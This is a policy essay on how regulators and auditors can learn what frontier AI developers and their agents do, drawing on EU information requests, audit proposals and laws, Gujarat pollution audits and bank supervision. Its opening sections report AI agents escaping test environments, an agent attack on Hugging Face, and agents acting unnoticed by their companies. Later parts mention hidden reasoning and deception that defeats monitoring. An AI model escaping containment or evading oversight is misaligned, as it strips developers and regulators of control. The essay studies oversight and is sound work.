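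In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing replies from both companies. Bloomberg's sources also dated the Commission's questions about the incidents to October, not 6 November, so either there was an earlier round of questions or one of the dates is wrong. The spokesperson did not say which questions the replies answered.

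### Reports without an overall picture

When reporters in Lisbon asked Virkkunen whether the companies had reported the incidents, as the Act requires, she said yes. The AI Office therefore received reports of events like the Hugging Face attack, which fell below California's threshold. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She explained that companies, not only OpenAI and Anthropic, are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

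That is a politician's summary of confidential files, and the published accounts give no example of an incident that a company had missed. It also doesn't explain why the Commission first heard about some cases from journalists. A company might not have noticed the incident, might have decided that it did not have to report it, or might still have been preparing its report when the story appeared. These explanations call for different responses, and counting the incident reports in the Commission's files would not show which one applies.

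### What a tailored question adds

An incident report describes an event that a company has decided is reportable. Officials can also learn about events the company decided not to report by asking how many incidents there were. Suppose AI agents leave a developer's test environment six times, and the developer reports four of these events but leaves out two that it considers minor. It can defend each omission as a reasonable reading of the rules. But if the AI Office asks how many times an agent left a test environment, however small the consequences, answering "four" would be false, and a log or an employee could later prove it.

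Questions can also help officials interpret what a safety report leaves out. If a report doesn't mention hidden reasoning, an official can ask whether the developer tested for it and, if so, demand the results. If the developer didn't test for it, the official has learned something about the company's risk assessment, which the Act requires.

Questions in a letter can keep up with the technology better than questions written into a disclosure law. Lawmakers adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and in November 2026 the Commission asked about a monitoring problem it had only recently heard about. The Scientific Panel may have helped with the questions. According to the European Commission's page on the panel, members held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Outside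 experts can suggest questions that officials would not have thought of, and officials can put the same questions to every developer and compare the answers.

### Where letters fall short

Officials still have to know roughly what they are looking for. The August letters went out about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and the subjects the Commission has described (security, outside testing and monitoring) were broad. The more specific questions came in November, after the companies had published accounts of what happened and journalists had investigated. Officials can discover an unknown incident by asking for the total number of incidents, but not by asking which models were involved in the ones they already know about.

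The people who answer are also rarely the people who know most. Mondaq advises companies to put their replies through "thorough internal review and verification" before sending them. This sensible advice should make the replies more accurate but also more guarded. Suppose the AI Office asks whether any staff objected to a model's release. A careful lawyer could truthfully answer that employees expressed a range of views and that management considered them all. In an interview, the official would immediately ask who objected and why.

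Follow-up questions take much longer by letter than in an interview. Ten weeks passed between the August requests and the November ones. At that pace, an official who needed five exchanges to get from "an agent left the test environment" to the reason nobody noticed would wait almost a year. An interviewer with the right engineer in the room could ask all five questions in an afternoon. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission was waiting for several companies and could set shorter deadlines, although companies can ask for extensions.

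The companies may also dispute whether they have to answer. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin reports that lawyers quoted in the press argue this exemption covers testing before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The dispute affects questions as well as fines, because Article 91 covers only information needed to assess compliance with the Act. A company that believes its internal tests are exempt could decline to describe them. Kwon and Casper identified this circular problem, in which a regulator needs facts about an internal system to establish that it may ask for them. Both companies have replied, but outsiders can't see how fully.

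A company's reply also doesn't prove that its claims are true. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three advocacy groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The Commission already has the legal power to do most of this, but by early December it had not announced an evaluation of either company's models.

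Testing a model in December can help officials assess its abilities, but it does not show what the model's agents did in July. To find that out, somebody has to search the company's records. Officials can prompt this search by asking the company how it would detect an escape, which logs it checked, and what period they cover. Because the Act also penalises negligent answers, a developer that reports "no further incidents" without looking may risk a penalty, although no court has tested this. Officials could also demand the logs and search them themselves, but there could be a lot to read, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack alone exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

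## Audits of frontier developers: proposed standards and new laws

The European Commission has received written answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it still has to find out whether they are true. An audit is one way to do this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In their definition of frontier AI auditing, independent outsiders with deep but secure access to confidential information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims and judge how well its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. They acknowledge that auditing of this kind does not exist yet.

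The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could expect more work if audits became compulsory.

### From a claim to a published finding

Suppose a developer claims that access to its model weights is restricted to authorised staff. Illinois now requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so auditors will probably have to check claims much like this one. Under the process that Brundage and colleagues propose, an audit would go roughly as follows:

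1. The auditor and the company agree what the claim means and what standard applies. "Authorised" needs a definition, which could come from the company's own security policy or an industry standard.
2. A contract sets the scope, such as which models, which data centres and what period.
3. The company opens its documents, logs and systems, and makes staff available. The most sensitive material may stay on its premises.
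4. The auditor gathers evidence by methods she chooses herself, and can widen the scope if something unexpected turns up.
5. The company reads the draft findings and corrects factual errors. The auditor keeps a record of its objections.
6. The auditor writes a report that gives her conclusion, her reasons, anything she had to leave out, and how confident she is.
7. The board, senior executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full report. Everyone else gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair.

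If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do. Economic reasoning about silence supports this inference when everyone knows the evidence exists.

Brundage and colleagues group their advice under eight principles. Auditors should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They should also look at the whole company, state their level of assurance, get deep but secure access, keep checking as things change, be independent and expert, use methods others can repeat, and report clearly.

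The advice to look at the whole company has the most practical consequences. An auditor can be right about what she examined and still give a false picture of the company. She may examine the flagship product while staff use a riskier internal model. The company may switch on a new tool after she leaves. Two components that are each safe may be dangerous together. The public product may be well protected while the servers that hold the weights are not. Brundage and colleagues call these "abstraction errors". To avoid them, they want auditors to examine computing hardware and decision-making as well as models.

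### Checking one claim in three ways

The auditor can start by reading the company's policy on access to weights, which might take her a day. She could find that the claim means very little, perhaps because any team leader can authorise anyone, or because the policy covers released models but not the versions still in training. But she can't tell from the policy whether anyone follows it.

Next she asks for the access log. Suppose it records 10,000 occasions in the past year when someone opened or copied weights. A computer can compare every name with the list of authorised staff in seconds, so she doesn't need a sample for that. The harder question is whether the people on the list had a reason to open the weights, because she has to look into each case individually. If 20 of the 10,000 entries were improper and she checks 200 at random, her chance of finding at least one is about

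1 − (1 − 200/10,000)²⁰ = 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

She would have to check about 1,400 entries for a 95 percent chance. She could do better by concentrating on suspicious entries, such as large copies made at night or access by people who resigned soon afterwards.

However carefully an auditor samples the log, it covers only the systems that write to it. It also records accounts rather than people, so every entry may show an authorised name even if several engineers share a password or an AI agent works under an engineer's login.

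Then the auditor asks an engineer, "If the usual system were down and you needed the weights tonight, what would you do?" The engineer might mention a backup on an old server that keeps no log, a password the whole team knows, or a copy in a customer's data centre. The auditor would not have found any of these in the policy or the log, and now she knows what to ask for next.

Some of the engineer's answers are stronger evidence than others. "We all use the shared password during outages" is strong evidence because it embarrasses the company and the auditor can check it. "Nobody ever does that" is weak because the engineer may not know what other teams do or may be protecting a colleague. The auditor can also learn how often something happens from a log, but not from one interview. So it makes sense to interview the engineer before choosing the sample, and to ask her afterward about anything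 the auditor finds in it.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's time and access limit how much of this she can do. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know what the auditor has ruled out.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Ability to query several versions of a model and switch off some safety filters; written statements from the company; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled testing to find; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
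| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across several departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
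| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; interviews with all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; material misrepresentations | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; several independent audit teams; unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

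At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. For the claim about weights, she would read the policy, question the head of security and find any obvious contradictions. At AAL-2 she could probably make all three checks, but she would still assume that her samples were representative and that nobody was actively deceiving her. At AAL-3 she could follow the engineer's remark to the old server without negotiating a new contract. AAL-4 is for readers who suspect the company of altering the log. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

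They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might become practical by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if investment started soon.

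The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These are small sums for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's stricter duties. The time that senior engineers would have to spend with auditors may be a bigger obstacle.

Interviews serve a different purpose at each level. At AAL-1, auditors ask key staff about governance and reporting lines, most of which a good organisation chart would show. At AAL-2, they ask people in safety, security, policy and product teams how the company really makes decisions, and compare the answers with the written policy. Brundage and colleagues also recommend interviews for poorly documented subjects, and note that conversations may reveal a habit of cutting corners, which could help auditors find weak safeguards.

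Auditors at AAL-2 are supposed to base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence and rely less on what the company tells them. Interviews are in some tension with this, because they too consist of what the company's people say. The example of the weights suggests that an auditor can reconcile the two by using the interview to decide where to look and basing her finding on what she sees there. But there may be no log showing whether scientists objected to a release, and the auditor would then have to weigh several people's accounts against each other.

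### What Illinois and California require

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Its law, SB 315, largely follows SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but also requires every large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check on whether developers meet the law's requirements for safety frameworks.

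Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have access to unredacted material. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains the law's detailed rules on auditors' competence and on publishing the report. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials may therefore see only the public version, which lacks the details they would need to judge whether the auditor did the job well.

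California instead regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). They may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but the fees may not depend on the result. They must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and changes in their funding, but the law does not require them to report what they found at any company.

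A developer might still pay for an assessment to help defend itself against lawsuits. If somebody sues over harm done by an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This also gives developers a reason to prefer an auditor who is likely to give a favourable assessment.

The second law, AB 1405, will ban anyone who isn't on a public register from selling or conducting audits of compliance with state AI law from 2029. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work, and bars individuals from auditing work they were materially responsible for as employees of the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final text only bars them from seeking or negotiating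 for one during the audit. Brundage and colleagues rightly want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditors and developers, since an auditor who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to please it.

AB 1405 requires auditors to list any gaps in the access or evidence they had. This list is useful for judging an audit, but the law only requires auditors to give the report to the company. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, and the agency can obtain the information it needs if it investigates an auditor for misconduct.

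| | Must a developer have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 if it is large | The developer | The developer | The public, with redactions; no state body has an explicit right to the full version |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may | The law gives no one a right to see it |
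| California AB 1405 | No | Whoever commissions the audit, from the register | The law allows the audited company to pay | The audited company |

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would break its promise without breaking the law. The Great American AI Act, a proposed federal law, was still a discussion draft when DLA Piper wrote about it in July.

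### Standards, scope and timing

All of these schemes depend on standards that hardly exist. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish both minimum and more demanding standards, according to the California State Assembly. Under the final law, the agency sets criteria for auditors and considers standards that others have written. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly because clear standards were lacking. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill "premature" and warned that a register without such standards would lead to audits of questionable quality.

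Illinois has a partial answer, because an auditor can at least check a company against its own framework. But a company whose framework contains only vague promises will pass easily, and the public may take the result as evidence that the company is safe. Financial auditors call a similar problem the "expectations gap". The public thinks a clean audit means there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

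The contract can also limit what an auditor finds. If it covers one model and one data centre, the auditor has no reason to ask about the old server. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company formally keep its commitments while nobody examines the most serious risks. Standard contract terms would help, as would giving auditors the right to widen the scope during the audit.

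Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes its models, filters and tools. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. They consider one or two checks a year enough for governance and safety culture, which change more slowly. An annual audit like the one in Illinois is therefore better suited to finding out how a company makes decisions than to establishing what its models can do, which is a reason to include interviews.

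### Who could do the auditing

Few people have the skills to audit frontier developers, and many of those who do have worked for these companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the audited company from leading an audit, but let shareholders take other roles if they disclose their holdings. To increase the number of auditors, they suggest accreditation, teams that combine large accounting firms with AI specialists, and extra training for academics. They also want carefully limited legal protection for auditors, who might otherwise refuse to audit the riskiest systems because a lawsuit could cost far more than the fee.

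The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other fields, auditors' rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients to keep each one at or below 15 percent, so most would have to find clients other than frontier developers or exceed the limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

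Governments could do the auditing themselves. A public auditor would not depend on developers for fees, could see secret intelligence about threats, and could pass its findings straight to officials with the power to act. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies usually do more of the auditing where risks are severe and evidence is sensitive, as they are in frontier AI. There is also some evidence that governments can do it well, since British and American government testers have found problems in models that developers then fixed before release.

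Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts and to keep pace with the industry. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. They would leave most of the auditing to private firms and non-profits, supervised by a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The proposed body could inspect auditors' work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation, and it could pay its staff more than a government department can.

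Their point about expertise is correct but proves less than it seems to, because by their own account private auditors are scarce too, and both sectors would recruit from the same small group. Better pay would help a private firm hire them, but a government could also decide to pay more. Oversight also needs public expertise, because officials who can't audit a developer themselves will struggle to recognise a bad audit, particularly in Illinois, where they have no explicit right to the full report. California's officials estimated that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill and covered registration and complaints, not repeating audits.

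Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Legislators writing the next laws will have to decide whether developers should keep choosing and paying their own auditors. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but auditors who want to be rehired still have a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues consider this risk serious and wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. They point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. In Gujarat, researchers tested a different way of choosing and paying pollution auditors.

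## Who picks and pays the auditor: two experiments in Gujarat

Gujarat, a state in western India, has three of the country's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to have an outside audit every year, because inspections by the state's Pollution Control Board did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, as AI developers will in Illinois. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when somebody else hires and pays the auditor.

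### Strict rules and cheap audits

The auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution, and reported to both the plant and the Board. The rules looked strict. Every audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate from the Board every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

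Before the experiment, officials, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements. Officials barely reviewed the reports, and industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the Board never followed them up.

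Illinois also relies on rules about auditors' competence and financial interests. Gujarat had similar rules for more than a decade, and they did not make its audits reliable.

### Four changes in one package

The researchers worked with the Board and used all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 plants under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

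- Assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Central pay: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a fund raised for the study, whatever they reported. This covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Repeat measurements: engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
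- A bonus for accuracy, in 2010 only: the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of 2010, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of ordinary plants, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports under each system with a second team's measurements at the same plants.

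### What the second team found

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for dust in chimney gas, and that 73 percent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges' measurements showed that only 19 percent of plants were in that band and 59 percent were over the limit. These measurements ruled out two other explanations for the suspicious clustering in the auditors' reports: that plants cleaned up exactly as much as the law required, or that friendly officials had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet.

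The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. The researchers suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper for an auditor than measuring how clean a plant was.

| | Plant hired and paid its auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to the second team | 19% | 14% |
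| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. It did not end them, as the remaining cluster of dust readings shows.

The reform seems to have worked more by changing auditors' incentives than by attracting more honest auditors. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. A direct comparison of these firms' readings with the second team's gave a less certain result in the same direction. This is encouraging for AI, because governments will have to work with the few auditors there are.

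About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Part of this result comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings almost halves the estimated reduction. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the estimate of how much pollution fell.

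Nearly all the improvement came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The Board's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The Board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70 percent when they found pollution more than ten times the limit.

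The reform also did little about plants that avoided audits. In both years, roughly 30 percent of plants under the reformed system filed no report, about the same share as before. Some were closed or exempt, but the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that did not file.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. According to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, Gujarat's regulator later issued new guidelines based on the findings. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

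### Which changes mattered

Every plant in the reformed system got all of the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers did not have enough plants to test the changes separately.

Reported pollution under the reformed system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, although something else that changed that winter might explain the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants soon after a college had checked one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

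There is no similar clue to separate the effect of random assignment from that of central pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when a central fund pays the fee. An assigned auditor who is paid too little to take measurements will probably invent them. And if nobody repeats the measurements, the auditor can collect a generous fee and still take a bribe. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

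This matters for AI because some proposals include only part of the package. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes a system of outside audits for AI and describes significant benefits from having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or from paying auditors out of a central fund. Gujarat provides good evidence for combining assigned auditors, central pay and repeat measurements, but a government that adopted only one of these could not count on an 80 percent fall in false reports.

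### Extra inspections at random

The Board also sent its own inspectors to plants, and the researchers ran a second experiment on these visits at the same time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the Board to assign the extra visits at random, so that officials could not send them all to the plants they suspected most.

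The extra visits raised compliance only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials had chosen themselves. When officials decided where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Most of the random visits therefore went to plants that officials already had reason to leave alone.

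Duflo and colleagues modeled how the Board picks plants so they could separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of choosing targets. They estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a simulation, since no group of plants received extra visits of the officials' own choosing. They also assumed that officials choose targets to reduce pollution as much as possible. Inspectors who took bribes or avoided powerful owners would reduce it less. The finding that random visits caught fewer extreme violators doesn't depend on the model.

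Officials were far from perfect at this. The same study found that they had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Early results from the United States also suggest that inspectors could choose better where to go. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* found that randomly assigned workplace safety inspections reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9 percent over five years, so random visits can help. But it estimated that inspectors could prevent 66 percent more injuries at the same cost if an algorithm sent them to the workplaces where a visit would help most.

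### Choosing where to look inside an AI company

Gujarat's Board had about 20,000 plants to monitor, but frontier developers are few enough that a government could visit them all. Its inspectors would therefore mainly have to choose which models, teams and logs to examine.

Suppose a developer has 100 internal projects, five of which have a serious safety problem. Ten random checks would find an average of 0.5 problems. If conversations with staff first narrowed the search to 20 projects that included four of the five, ten random checks among those 20 would find an average of two, four times as many.

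But inspectors who only followed tips would never find the fifth problem, and the company might learn which projects they ignore. Some random checks would guard against both risks. They would also show how good the tips are, just as the random visits in Gujarat showed that officials already knew roughly where the worst polluters were.

### Repeating an AI audit

Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because a second team could sample the same chimney or drain with the same equipment. Some AI audit work can be repeated in the same way. If a developer keeps a copy of the exact model version and its settings, a second team can rerun a test of the model's hacking ability. The second team can also draw a new sample from the same access log.

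Many important findings are judgements on which two competent, honest auditors may disagree, such as whether safeguards are good enough or whether managers took a scientist's objection seriously. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would encourage auditors to guess what that team will say, and so to favour conventional answers over worrying ones.

Interviews are especially hard to repeat. An engineer remembers the first interview and may have spoken to the company's lawyers since, so the second team may learn only whether she can give the same account again. The team would usually learn more by asking a different engineer about the same event, or by looking for the server or message she mentioned.

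AI tools could make second checks cheaper, but they may repeat the first checker's mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks will probably share that system's blind spots. The same problem can affect two AI auditors. Suppose each misses 20 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both will miss

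0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12 percent.

### Assigning and paying AI auditors

The Gujarat researchers could assign auditors at random because 42 audit firms were working there in 2009. After excluding auditors with conflicts of interest, a government might find only two or three that could audit a frontier developer. A random choice among three firms would be fairly predictable, and a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them by offering them other work.

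Even so, assigning auditors could help without a lottery, because the main benefit is that the company can't choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A public body could appoint the auditor, although developers would then have a reason to lobby that body. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business takes a long time, as it certainly does in frontier AI. They also note that auditors in a market with few firms may have more reason to protect their reputations. But American experience suggests that concern for reputation doesn't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

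Paying auditors from a central fund looks like the easiest change to copy. A government could finance the fund with a levy on developers, which would work as well with five developers as with 500. Setting the auditors' fee would be harder than in Gujarat, where they had a standard list of measurements. Someone auditing an AI developer for a flat fee would have a reason to ignore an unexpected lead, so the fund would need a way to pay for extra work.

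In most outside audits of algorithms, the audited company still pays the auditor, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*. The paper gives its highest grade for independence to auditors whom someone other than the company appoints and pays, and who have enforceable rights of access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where clients pay directly, publishing the terms of the audit may improve its quality. That would be easier to introduce, but the auditor would still want the client to hire her again.

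A government copying these changes would also have to get the reports to someone who can act on them. Gujarat's auditors sent their findings to the Board, and the plants that cleaned up were the ones the Board was most likely to punish. In Illinois, where officials may never see the full report, a developer might have much less to fear from an honest auditor.

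## Bank examiners and nuclear resident inspectors

In Gujarat, an auditor spent about a day at each plant per season. Large banks get much closer attention through supervision, in which government examiners follow them all year, read their internal reports, question their managers and can order them to change. Examiners can keep asking questions and act on the answers themselves, unlike California's officials, who receive a form, or an auditor, who writes a report and leaves. American nuclear regulators go further and station inspectors at the plants they regulate.

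### How examiners learn about a bank

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises companies such as Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. All six authors worked at the New York Fed, and they set out to explain what supervisors do, not to judge whether the supervision works.

Examiners start with documents. Every large bank files standard reports, which examiners use to compare banks and follow each one over time. Examiners can also request any report or data the bank produces, and they receive regular internal reports, some of them daily. They are especially interested in papers written for the board and senior managers, because these show what people knew when they made a decision. There is far too much to read closely, so examiners mostly look for changes and use them to decide what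 to ask about.

Each of the largest companies has its own team, whose members meet different people there:

| Member of the team | Whom they meet | What they try to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Senior supervisory officer | The chief executive and the board | The company as a whole |
| Financial analyst | The chief financial officer | Earnings, capital and access to cash |
| Business line specialist | The heads of the main businesses | How the company makes its money |
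| Corporate function specialist | The chief operating officer | Governance, pay incentives and plans for a failure |
| Risk specialist | Internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff | What could go wrong, and how the company controls it |

Some meetings between examiners and bank managers have a fixed agenda. In others, managers talk about whatever they think is important, and examiners ask about recent decisions. For example, they ask "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" or what analysis the managers did first. A manager can't answer these questions by reading out a figure from a report. The answer shows whether anyone looked at the evidence, which examiners can then ask to see.

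Examiners also ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. A written request does not allow this check, since the company's lawyers settle on one answer before replying. Officials could, for example, separately ask an AI developer's head of safety and its head of product who could have stopped the last release. If the two gave different names, officials would learn of a disagreement that a single written answer would not show.

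When a subject needs more than a meeting, the team can open a formal examination. It announces the examination in a letter, asks for information, sets out its questions in a memo, tests individual transactions if necessary, presents its findings to the bank and sends a final report. In 2014, examinations and other in-depth work took up about 40 percent of the time staff spent on the largest companies. Routine monitoring and other tasks took up the rest.

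### What inspections changed in Italy and Portugal

Economists have measured the effect of inspections on one kind of concealment. A bank whose borrower is failing should record a loss, but it may lend the borrower a little more instead. If a company can't pay €50,000 of interest on a €1 million loan, the bank can lend it another €50,000, and the loan still looks healthy on paper. Economists call such borrowers "zombie" firms. The bank's filings may add up, but they rest on the mistaken judgement that the borrower will repay.

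*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) studies surprise inspections of Italian mutual banks, small local lenders, between 2010 and 2017. Each year the Bank of Italy excluded banks that had passed its preliminary tests and inspected about 77 of the roughly 143 that remained eligible. A confidential computer rule ranked the eligible banks, and the number of inspectors available in each region determined how far down the list inspections went. The researchers argue that this made the choice among eligible banks as good as random.

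The study had no access to the selection rule or to the ranks of the banks that were not inspected, so its evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat lottery. But the inspected and uninspected banks looked similar beforehand and were not already diverging.

An inspection team usually had five members, three from Rome and two from the local office who knew the area's businesses. Local inspectors could not lead the team, a rule meant to stop them from going easy on a bank they knew. At the bank, the team could read loan applications, approval papers, records of collateral, and emails between the bank and its borrowers, none of which were in the bank's regular filings.

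In the quarter after an inspection, the stock of loans that banks classified as bad rose by about 3.6 percent compared with eligible banks that inspectors had not visited. The money that inspected banks set aside for losses rose by 3.8 percent. The speed of the change suggests that inspectors found existing problems, since a gradual decline in the loans would have shown up more slowly. Total lending fell by 2.3 percent, entirely through cuts to weak borrowers, and recovered within two years. Inspected banks also replaced more of their board members and hired more staff for internal control.

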